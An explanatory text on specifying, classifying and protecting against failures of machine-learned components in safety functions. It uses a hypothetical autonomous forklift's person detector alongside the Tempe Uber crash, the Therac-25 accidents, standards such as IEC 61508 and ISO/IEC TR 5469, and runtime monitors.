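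The checklist also covered the initial state of every internal variable and outside connection, so that the program would not start with an incorrect value for the valve's position. Another question was whether start-up, normal operation and shutdown had separate requirements. That question might have exposed the fault in Kletz's reactor, where freezing the cooling flow was most dangerous just after the reactant went in. Other questions covered speed and accuracy, the program's self-checks, and what the operator should see at any time.

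Engineers number each requirement and record which part of the design implements it and which test checks it, a practice called traceability. Suppose the forklift has to brake if no camera image arrives for 0.2 seconds. The record links that requirement to a timer in the controller's program and to a test in which someone pulls out the camera cable and measures the delay. The record also makes it easy to spot requirements with no test and code not linked to any requirement. Such code may be unnecessary or may point to a gap in the specification. If the 0.2 seconds later becomes 0.1, the record shows what to rewrite and retest.

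Brazendale and Lloyd distinguish verification, checking that the developers built the product right, from validation, checking that they built the right product. Traceability helps mainly with verification. The reactor's programmers could have traced their frozen valves to a written instruction and found nothing wrong. Brazendale and Lloyd noted that mathematical proof has the same limit, because it can show that a design meets its specification but cannot reveal what the specification's writers failed to foresee.

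### Why nobody can specify "person"

"Brake for any person in the forklift's path" is a clear instruction to a human driver. To turn it into a conventional software requirement, someone would have to define a person in terms of pixels. An upright shape between 1.5 and 2 metres tall with a head and two legs excludes a kneeling man and a woman whose legs are behind a pallet, and "head" and "leg" would also need definitions. A looser definition that includes both people may also include a coat on a hook.

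The National Academies conclude that it is unclear how to specify, for example, that an image contains a car. Researchers can state some narrower properties exactly, such as that a model's answer must stay the same when the pixels change by less than a set amount. For some models, they can prove that it does. But the answer can stay the same and still be wrong, and the proofs do not scale to large networks.

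Some learned components are much easier to specify. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) considers a model that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery. Engineers can measure the charge in a laboratory, so they could require the estimate to be within, say, three percentage points of the measured value. Specification is hardest when the right answer depends on human recognition, as with the forklift.

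In such cases the data act as the specification. The National Academies note that this specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. Developers have to assume that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. For example, if the detector has learned from people 3 and 5 metres away, it should recognise a person at 4 metres. Conventional programs can break this assumption, as Littlewood and colleagues warned. Learned detectors would be useless if the assumption didn't hold much of the time, but nothing guarantees that it will hold for a particular person in a particular aisle.

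Written specifications also have gaps, as HSE's 15 incidents show, but a reviewer can read a 40-page document and ask what happens if someone is lying on the floor. A reviewer who looked through 200,000 images couldn't be sure that this case was missing unless the labellers had recorded each person's posture. Developers can trace a safety requirement to the data meant to teach it and to the tests that check the result, but not to the weights, because no identifiable group of weights carries out a given requirement.

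### The data set as an engineered part

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives the car industry guidance on this. It extends the car standards for faults (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise without a fault (ISO 21448) to learned components. It also gives the data set its own lifecycle. For the forklift, developers would first analyse which gaps or errors in the data could cause the system to miss a person, and write data requirements to prevent them. Next they would design the data set by choosing sites, cameras and labelling rules, and collect and label the images. They would then verify the data set against the requirements, validate it against its purpose, and maintain it as the warehouse changed.

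*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for each AI safety requirement to be linked to the data requirements in both directions. For example, engineers should be able to trace the requirement that the detector recognise kneeling people to the rule that put kneeling people into the training set, and anyone who proposes dropping those images to save money should be able to find out why they are there. Anyone who later argues that the detector is safe, for example with the AMLAS method for learned components, can use the same links.

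The guidance does not specify how many kneeling people are enough. ISO acknowledges that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on process or product. It also leaves hazard analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the further assumption that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the learned part. According to the framework, no one has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. The forklift's developers did it when they derived a limit of 1 miss in 25,000 for the detector.

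A separate series of standards, ISO/IEC 5259, covers data quality for AI in general. In April 2025 the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed the parts on terminology and management as published and the part on measuring data quality as still in development.

### Four requirements for the forklift

Developers can't define a person, but they can limit where the forklift works, set rules for the data, require a level of performance and decide what the forklift does when the detector is unsure. The figures in the four requirements below are assumed.

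The first requirement sets the operational design domain:

> The forklift shall drive itself only in the aisles on its map, at no more than 2 metres per second, and in light of at least 100 lux. Otherwise it shall stop.

In 2016 guidance, the United States asked developers of automated cars for the same kind of information: speeds, roads, geographic area and environmental conditions. The forklift can check its limits with a position sensor, a wheel sensor and a light meter, so the requirement is nearly as testable as one for a valve. But the requirement doesn't specify what people wear or how they move. The developers could add "people in ordinary work clothes", but then the forklift would have to check the clothes with its camera, and the National Academies warn that a check that relies on a learned component makes errors of its own.

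The second requirement concerns the data:

> The training set shall contain at least 500 images of people for every combination of five postures, four distances and three light levels. Two people shall label each image independently, and a third shall settle disagreements. No person or warehouse in the test set shall appear in the training set.

The first sentence deals with coverage and balance. It requires at least 500 images for each of 60 combinations, or 30,000 in total. An equal minimum for rare combinations matters because training favours common ones. If the developers also included ten kinds of clothing and four degrees of concealment, they would have 2,400 combinations and need 1.2 million images. At some point they will have to stop adding conditions, or stage and simulate the rarer scenes. But simulated images differ from real ones, and the National Academies list that difference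 as another source of distribution shift.

The labelling rule matters as much for test data as for training data. If the labellers and the detector both overlook a person in a test image, the test counts the miss as a correct answer. Labellers are most likely to overlook people in the dark or half behind a rack, who are also hard for the detector to find, so the measured miss rate can be too low for the people the detector is likely to miss.

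*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists independence and completeness among the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 requires of data. A random split of the forklift's images would put one image of an encounter in the training set and the next, taken a fraction of a second later, in the test set. The detector could then do well on the test by recognising one man's coat. Putting all the images from each warehouse in the same set makes the test harder and its result more trustworthy. The data requirement doesn't settle whether 500 images are enough, because no accepted formula converts a number of images into a miss rate. It also doesn't cover postures missing from the list.

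The third requirement is for performance, by group and distance:

> For each posture, the detector shall recognise the person before the forklift is within 4 metres, and shall fail to do so in no more than 1 encounter in 25,000.

The 4 metres are the forklift's stopping distance plus a 1-metre margin. At 2 metres per second, a forklift that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to brake. It travels another metre in the half second the computer and brakes take to respond.

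An overall miss rate can hide a dangerously high miss rate for one group. Suppose kneeling people make up 2 per cent of the test images that show people. A detector that misses 15 per cent of kneeling people and 0.2 per cent of everyone else has an overall miss rate of 0.5 per cent. Separate rates for each group also let a buyer recalculate the overall rate for another site. If a new packing line raised the share of kneeling people to 10 per cent, the same detector would miss about 1.7 per cent overall. The National Academies describe this problem in medical imaging, where a model trained on data from a university hospital may be used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

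The company also has to decide who bears the risk. If kneeling workers accounted for 1 encounter in 50 and the limit applied only to the overall rate, the detector could miss 1 kneeling worker in 500 and still comply, provided it never missed anyone else. A separate limit for each posture rules this out, but it doesn't cover groups that nobody thought to separate, such as people in dark coats. It also doesn't provide a way to demonstrate such a low miss rate for people the forklift seldom encounters.

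The last requirement covers doubt:

> If the detector's score is between 0.1 and 0.5, or crosses 0.5 more than once in a second, the forklift shall slow to 0.5 metres per second until the score settles.

Safety engineers have traditionally tried to remove uncertainty, but the National Academies argue that a system with imperfect sensing should hedge against it. For example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches. If the forklift slows to 0.5 metres per second when a detection is uncertain, it can stop in less than 40 centimetres. But this requirement only helps if the detector's score reflects the uncertainty. A score of 0.02 for a kneeling man is wrong but doesn't indicate any doubt, and monitors that look for unfamiliar images can miss him too. The forklift may also slow down for so many shadows that the staff ask for the rule to be relaxed.

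These requirements affect one another. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes repeated feedback between the learned part and the safety requirements of the system around it. If the developers cannot get the miss rate for kneeling people low enough, they can lower the speed limit, or the company can move the packing work out of the aisles.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo travelling at about 45 mph, was fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that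 the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
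| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software's predictions depended on an object's tracking history as well as its class. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Without those positions, it could not work out that the woman was moving across the road. It treated objects in the class "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would probably follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks only after tracking them continuously as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

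The missing requirement was to predict every object's path from all its recorded positions, whatever its class. It would have been easy to write, unlike a definition of "person". A second requirement could have made the car slow down when an object near its path kept changing class. An unknown object on the road was this system's closest equivalent to an out-of-range input, and the software assumed that such an object was standing still.

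Uber already knew about the hazard. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators for such encounters using motorised dummies on a closed course. It relied on the operator to handle what the software could not, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

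The stated operating conditions did not help either. Uber limited tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but set no limit on lighting. The software would not start away from a mapped route, but the operator had to monitor the weather.

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, other design rules restricted what it could do. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a full stop from 20 metres per second, roughly the car's speed, takes about 42 metres, a distance the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The software also delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually,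 rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In simulations that Volvo ran afterwards, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

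The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

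After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian may intend to cross between crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber, which already knew the details of the crash, then simulated it with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross its path and braked in time.

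## Deciding whether a learned component may perform a safety function

The forklift's developers can write requirements for a learned detector, but they still have to decide whether to let it perform a safety function. For almost three decades, most functional safety standards forbade this, advised against it or didn't mention it.

### The old exclusions

*Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an article from the process safety consultancy Kenexis, traces the exclusion to 1996. That year's version of ISA 84, an American standard for safety systems in the process industry, did not allow AI as a technique for achieving functional safety. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, has a similar clause for companies that configure a general-purpose programmable controller for safety work. One of its conditions is that "the system does not use artificial intelligence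 or dynamic reconfiguration". Dynamic reconfiguration means that a system rearranges its own functions while it runs.

Kenexis gives two reasons for the exclusion. Developers do not produce AI systematically, and people cannot understand how it reaches its decisions, so checking that it does its job is difficult at best. Chemical plants lost little from the exclusion, because a pressure sensor and a few lines of logic are usually enough for a shutdown system.

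IEC 61508 is less clear. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, reports that Part 3, which covers software, does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The forklift's brake needs SIL 2, so the standard advises against the detector but does not ban it. "Not recommended" is a grade in the standard's tables of methods. Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains in a course chapter on IEC 61508 that the grade is strong advice against a method, and that a developer who uses the method anyway should justify the choice.

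The entry also seems to cover only some uses of AI. Engineers usually cite it as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Fault correction means noticing that part of a running system has gone wrong and working around it. The matching description in Part 7 is favourable, and in the sentence Analog Devices quotes from it, AI may support "supervisory actions" in "diverse channels of a system". If a strip of the forklift's camera image were missing and a learned program filled the gap from earlier images, the entry would advise against that at SIL 2. The detector doesn't correct faults, so on a literal reading the entry doesn't apply to it.

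This doesn't amount to permission. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, because Part 3 expects safety software to have a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour, and she considers all four difficult to achieve with a learned component. "Does not permit" is stronger than the table entry's wording, but Lundteigen is probably right about the outcome. An assessor who applied the ordinary requirements to the detector would reject it without needing a clause about AI.

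By contrast, ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, allows AI. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023), a talk by the consultant Doug Nix, quotes the 2023 edition as stating that designers can use AI in the safety-related parts of a control system, but that the software clause gives no specific requirements for it. Nix objected that this allowed machine learning without any guidance or validation requirements. Analog Devices found no mention of AI in the car standard ISO 26262, although AI already appeared to be widely used in new cars.

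### Usage levels and technology classes

In January 2024 ISO and IEC published their first joint guidance on the question, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers call TR 5469. It covers three uses of AI. In the first, a learned component carries out the safety function, as when the forklift's detector triggers the brakes. In the second, conventional protection guards equipment that AI controls, as when a laser scanner stops a forklift steered by a neural network. In the third, engineers use AI to develop a safety function.

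TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Ladkin (2024) warns in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that this distinction matters less outside the standards world, because courts and other organisations treat even informative IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

The committee classifies AI in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes how close the AI is to the safety function. The six levels below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of the report. The forklift examples are invented.

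| Level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make the function's decisions automatically | The detector decides when to brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make those decisions | A learned monitor warns that the brakes are wearing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A language model writes the code that decides when to brake |
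| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A learned tool suggests scenes for testing |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The detector slows the forklift early, so a laser scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A program on a separate computer counts pedestrians for the warehouse planners |

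The same device can need different treatment at different sites. The committee notes that its assessment of a diagnostic tool at level A2 may depend on how much the system relies on the tool. The learned monitor adds a little protection if mechanics inspect the forklift's brakes every week, but if they inspect them only when the monitor gives a warning, a missed warning leaves the vehicle running on worn brakes.

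The technology class describes how far existing methods can deal with the AI. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, developers cannot identify methods that would achieve it.

The committee allows Class I for trained parameters that people can analyse and verify. An example is a formula for the forklift's stopping distance in metres, *d* = *tv* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. A training program could estimate *t* and *a* from 500 test stops. If it returned 0.5 seconds and 1 metre per second squared, an engineer could check both numbers using a stopwatch and the brake maker's data. Nobody can check the detector's 20 million weights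 this way, and the committee expects deep learning models to fall into Class II or III. But the code that multiplies and adds those weights is ordinary software that existing standards can cover, so one component can contain parts from different classes.

The level and the class together determine which requirements apply:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional methods | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
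| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model must also finish learning before it enters service. It may continue to learn while in use only at level D.

The committee leaves developers to choose the additional methods for Class II rather than listing them. It divides the development of a learned component into collecting data, training and producing outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that achieve them and set acceptance criteria. For the detector's data, one property might be coverage of different postures. The method would be to have labellers record each person's posture, and the criterion might be the 500 images per combination in the forklift's data requirement. The developers then have to argue that all their criteria together make the risk acceptable.

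The scheme is weak here because a component belongs in Class II if its developers can find methods that reduce the risk enough, and whether they can is what a buyer wants to know. So a buyer can't use the detector's class to decide how much evidence to demand. Assessors need the evidence to determine the class, and two of them could disagree about the same evidence. The committee calls the table an example of a classification scheme.

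### The forklift under two designs

In the first design, the camera and detector are the forklift's only means of finding people. The detector makes the braking decision, so it is at level A1. If its developers can show with additional methods that it misses at most 1 encounter in 25,000, it is in Class II and they may use it. If they can't, it is in Class III and the scheme offers no way to approve the design.

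In the second design, a laser scanner and a conventional controller stop the forklift for any object within its stopping distance. The detector's only function is to slow the forklift early when it recognises a person, so it is classified at level C. One of the committee's examples for that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the system has to act.

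Even at level C, the company could come to depend on the detector without meaning to. Suppose the detector slows the forklift in time in nine encounters out of ten. The scanner then has to prevent a serious hit once every 1,000 hours instead of once every 100. With the same tolerable rate of 5 hits per 10 million hours, the company might relax the scanner's limit:

(5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour) ÷ (1/1,000 per hour) = 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000.

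A scanner system that may miss 1 encounter in 2,000 is cheaper than one that may miss only 1 in 20,000. But if the company chooses the cheaper scanner and new lamps then make the detector useless, the scanner again faces an encounter every 100 hours, and serious hits rise to 5 per million hours, ten times the rate the company will tolerate. With the cheaper scanner, the detector therefore no longer fits the committee's description of level C, which covers AI whose failure is "not critical to the level of acceptable risk". To keep the detector at level C, the company has to design the scanner as if the detector weren't there.

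AI at level C can also increase the risk. If the company let the forklift drive faster whenever the detector detected nobody, the scanner might have to act more often. With twice as many encounters, the forklift would hit people twice as often, even if the scanner still met its original limit.

Levels C and D can be hard to separate, as one published design shows. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a warning system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed space, one learned model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and a second forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes dangerous. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves if hydrogen reaches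 4 per cent of the air, the lowest concentration that can burn.

Flehmig and colleagues place their AI at level D because the shutdown works independently of it. The separation looks sound, although the AI and the shutdown system use the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could mislead both. But the forecasts are meant to help operators avoid an emergency shutdown, which lowers the demand rate on the shutdown system, so level C seems a better fit. The models would then need additional methods, whereas at level D the class of the AI makes no difference. The practical difference may be small here, since the design already checks incoming data, monitors for unusual inputs and has a human supervisor. However, a less careful developer could use the level D label to avoid adding such safeguards.

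The study also does not address the harder problem of showing that a learned model is good enough for a safety function. Its models performed well on data from hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, with an average error in concentration of about 0.018, close to the sensors' precision of 0.01. Nobody had to show that this was sufficient, because the conventional shutdown performs the safety function.

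### Ladkin's objections

Ladkin's main complaint is that the committee's description of AI leaves out one of its earliest safety-critical uses. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft. The aim was to let the pilot keep control even if the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces, for example through battle damage.

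Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers. The passages he quotes describe AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model to produce an output, such as a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that the rest of the software consults. An adaptive controller's network, however, does not query a separate store of knowledge, and it issues commands rather than predictions. The passages also treat the algorithm as ordinary software with no safety role of its own, but a wrong command from an adaptive controller can cause harm directly.

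His quotations differ from the published report in wording and clause number, and probably come from a draft. In the published version, knowledge is stored in the trained parameters, which the model uses to compute an output from its inputs. That description fits a neural network that flies an aircraft as well as one that recognises people. The committee now also calls complex trained parameters a major challenge, and limits its reassurance about existing standards to the code that runs those parameters. This answers much of his objection, though it wasn't written as a reply to him.

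Ladkin's conclusion still holds for many adaptive controllers, but for a different reason. Some of them continue to learn in flight, and the committee allows learning in service only at level D, which is reserved for AI that has no effect on safety functions. A network that moves an aircraft's control surfaces can hardly qualify for that level.

He also suggests that it is more useful for an assessor to ask whether a model is accurate, meaning that its answers match the real world, and whether it is traceable, meaning that it can produce the reasoning behind them. A model can be accurate even when its subject is vague, as with a network that finds abnormal areas in medical scans. For safety, Ladkin thinks it is enough to know which questions the model must answer for the rest of the system and whether there is a good argument that it answers them accurately. The forklift uses its detector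 only to determine whether a person is in its path. This keeps the assessment manageable, but Ladkin leaves open how to turn accuracy into a measure of risk, which he calls "the big question".

### The next standards

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a series numbered TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses of AI, to go alongside existing functional safety standards. According to the British standards body BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives application examples, and its committee vote closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft and wrote that no standard on the subject existed.

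The IEC is also preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. It sent the draft of Part 4, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), to national committees on 14 February 2025 for a vote that closed on 9 May. The draft adds definitions for classes of software technology, with artificial intelligence named in brackets. The IEC evidently means to deal with AI in the new edition, but we can't tell from the definitions what the other parts will permit. In January 2026 a catalogue of European standards still listed Part 4 as unpublished, with a planned date of 7 September 2026. That date may have slipped, so a buyer should check which edition a supplier has used.

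Suppliers may be affected before any of this becomes a full standard. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expect certification bodies to "require" technical reports and specifications in practice. They also report that leadership of the committees has moved from consultants to large companies. NVIDIA led the work on TR 5469 and shared the lead on IEC 61508 with Siemens. NVIDIA sells AI hardware, so it benefits from rules that allow AI, but national committees vote on the drafts.

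### A separate process in aviation

Aviation authorities have added a process for learned components, so developers don't have to claim that a set of weights meets rules meant for lines of code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance, and it covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have taken a similar approach in a joint document, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

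EASA's 2020 roadmap, as Myklebust and colleagues summarise it, grades AI differently. Its first level is for AI that assists people, its second for AI that collaborates with them and its third for AI that works autonomously. Pai's taxiway sign detector would fit the first level because it warns a crew who are also watching for signs. The forklift's detector would fit the third because it brakes without anyone's approval. A buyer needs to know both grades, because the TR 5469 levels depend mainly on how the AI relates to the safety function, while EASA's depend on how much a person can still do about the AI's mistakes.

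Myklebust and colleagues propose an approach for industrial plants that is close to the aviation one. They expect AI to become part of a safety function only "in rare cases", and for those they add phases to the safety lifecycle that existing functional safety standards don't cover. In these phases, the company would decide what the AI may do, analyse the hazards it introduces, prepare data, train and test the model, monitor its inputs for changes once it is in use, and decide when to retrain it.

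### Exclusion, confinement or admission

The case for excluding learned components is strongest where a conventional device can do the job, because a simple trip is easier to check. It is weaker where no such device exists. Kenexis argues that traditional sensors cannot detect people on a road, so banning learned components there would rule out the protection altogether. Fulton and Barrett made a similar complaint about the treatment of computers in the 1980s. A company that keeps AI out of its safety functions may also still use it to run the equipment, and the AI's mistakes there will place demands on the conventional protection.

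One compromise is to allow learned components only at low integrity levels, as the IEC 61508 entry on AI suggests. This limits how much people rely on a component that nobody fully understands, and a less strict failure target takes less testing to demonstrate. The compromise works well for functions that are rarely needed. At SIL 1, a low-demand protection function may fail up to 1 in 10 times it is needed, and a detector that misses 1 person in 100 would meet that limit.

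No such relief applies to the forklift's brake, because it has to act so often. Suppose the company accepted 20 times as many serious hits, or 1 per 100,000 hours, the most lenient end of SIL 1 for high demand. With an encounter every 100 hours, the brake could still miss only 1 encounter in 1,000. A detector that misses 1 in 100 would miss ten times too many. So a rule that allowed AI at SIL 1 and banned it at higher levels would allow the detector in some equipment that seldom needs it and keep it out of most warehouses.

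Those who favour fully admitting learned components to safety functions can point to hazards that only such components can recognise, but they have to accept a heavier burden of proof. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution whose working group included former safety and nuclear inspectors, acknowledges that the way developers build AI differs from what conventional standards recommend. Where it differs, the guidance asks developers for alternative safety arguments that still meet those standards' principles. It also recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. European machinery law adds further conditions.

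This seems a reasonable standard for developers, but a demanding one. For the first forklift design, they would need convincing evidence of no more than 1 miss in 25,000 encounters, including encounters with people in postures and clothing that the test images hardly cover. The second design is much easier to defend today, because the scanner can meet its limit by conventional means whatever the detector does. However, the warehouse would lose time, because a scanner that can't distinguish a person from a pallet will stop the forklift for both.

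## Protecting people when the learned component is wrong

The laser scanner in the second forklift design follows a rule much older than machine learning, that the equipment that protects people should be separate from the equipment that runs the machine. A chemical plant, for example, might use one computer to hold a reactor at its working temperature and a separate shutdown system, with its own sensor and valve, to shut off the feed if the temperature goes too high.

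Engineers separate control from protection mainly because a control failure is often what creates the need for protection. If the same computer does both jobs, the fault that overheats the reactor may also disable the trip that should shut it down. A separate trip is also small enough to check thoroughly, and the plant can change its control program every month without affecting the trip. Another reason for separation is that nobody can list all the ways a learned detector might fail, so the protection should not depend on such a list.

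### The Therac-25

AECL, a Canadian company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. The machine could treat a patient with an electron beam, or fire a high-intensity beam at a foil to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. On two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, software mainly made the machine more convenient to operate. *System Safety*, a teaching page from Computing Cases, explains that the Therac-25 lacked many of the earlier models' hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action unless some condition holds. Its safety depended almost entirely on software.

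*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, AECL, blamed a microswitch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. AECL claimed that its repair had made the machine 100,000 times safer, but more overdoses followed. In Tyler, Texas, patients died because of a software error that appeared only when an operator edited a prescription very quickly. While AECL was working on a correction, a different software defect caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington.

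The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25 in Tyler, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Accident records rarely offer a comparison this close to a controlled one, though the two machines differed in other ways.

The Therac-25 had ion chambers to check the radiation dose, but this check failed when it was needed. The chambers could not accurately measure a beam as intense as the unspread one, so they indicated a low dose during a massive overdose.

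In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that software corrections were not enough and told AECL to add a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. An FDA official later wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe.

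Simple protection can also contain mistakes. AECL's description of the turntable interlock swapped "high" and "low" signals. But an FDA reviewer found the mistake by reading the description, whereas nobody could find a mistake in a detector by reading its weights.

Leveson and Turner advised engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and not to make software solely responsible for safety. They also warned against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on software alone, since AECL had left software out of its first safety analysis and had responded slowly to reports from hospitals. They noted in 1993 that where companies still used hardware interlocks, software often controlled them. Leveson made the same complaint in *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents. The forklift's scanner has this weakness if its stop signal passes through the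 computer that runs the detector. Wiring the scanner directly to the drive's power switch avoids it.

### Interlocks

The forklift's laser scanner is an interlock. It sweeps a beam across a plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The designer sets a protective field in front of the vehicle, and if anything enters it, the scanner cuts drive power and the brakes engage. A 4-metre field gives a 1-metre margin, the same as in the detector's requirement.

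The scanner can stop the vehicle for a person the detector misses, whether the cause is a dark coat, new lamps or a crashed program, because it doesn't use the detector's output. But it won't detect a person whose body is above or below the plane of its beam, and it can't stop the vehicle in time for someone who steps out from behind a rack 1.5 metres ahead. It also stops for pallets, and if that happens every few minutes, the staff may shrink its field or switch it off, much as operators in the 1980s stopped trusting trips that acted for no reason.

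### A monitor with a fallback controller

An interlock usually just stops the machine. When engineers want something less abrupt, they use the simplex design, which has two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be learned, normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if the advanced one stayed in charge until the next check. If not, the monitor immediately switches to the simple controller.

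Suppose a learned program steers the forklift and sets its speed, and the monitor checks the gap to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the monitor has to hand over when the gap falls to 3.2 metres, the stopping distance of 3 metres plus the 0.2 metres the forklift covers between checks. This assumes the obstacle stands still and the learned program does not accelerate between checks. A person walking towards the forklift at 1.5 metres per second would cover 3.9 metres in the 2.6 seconds before it stops, so the monitor would have to hand over at 7.1 metres. The assumption about people affects this distance more than any detail of the learned program does.

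This design catches bad commands from the learned controller without anyone having to explain them. But the monitor needs a correct measurement of the gap. If that measurement comes from the learned detector and the detector misses a person, the monitor lets the forklift drive on. So the simplex design suits learned control better than learned perception. To catch the detector's mistakes, the monitor needs a separate sensor or some sign in the detector's output that it has gone wrong.

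Brazendale and Lloyd's 1989 paper on software lists an early method of this second kind, the watchdog timer, which a working program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a safe response. A watchdog timer would run out if the detector stopped sending scores, but not if a score was wrong.

Yang and Wang's *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor, FAME, that also checks the content of the output. It applies a rule written in a formal language for signals that change over time. The rule requires a camera model's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images for any object the model has classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres. Yang and Wang tested FAME in a driving simulator with 100 ordinary scenes and 100 made difficult by rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians.

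The model broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor detected 29 of these violations. In one of the 29, low sun blinded the camera and the model missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor detected the error because a person it had been tracking disappeared. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes, although with only 100 runs the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. The monitor used less than a thousandth as much processor time as the model.

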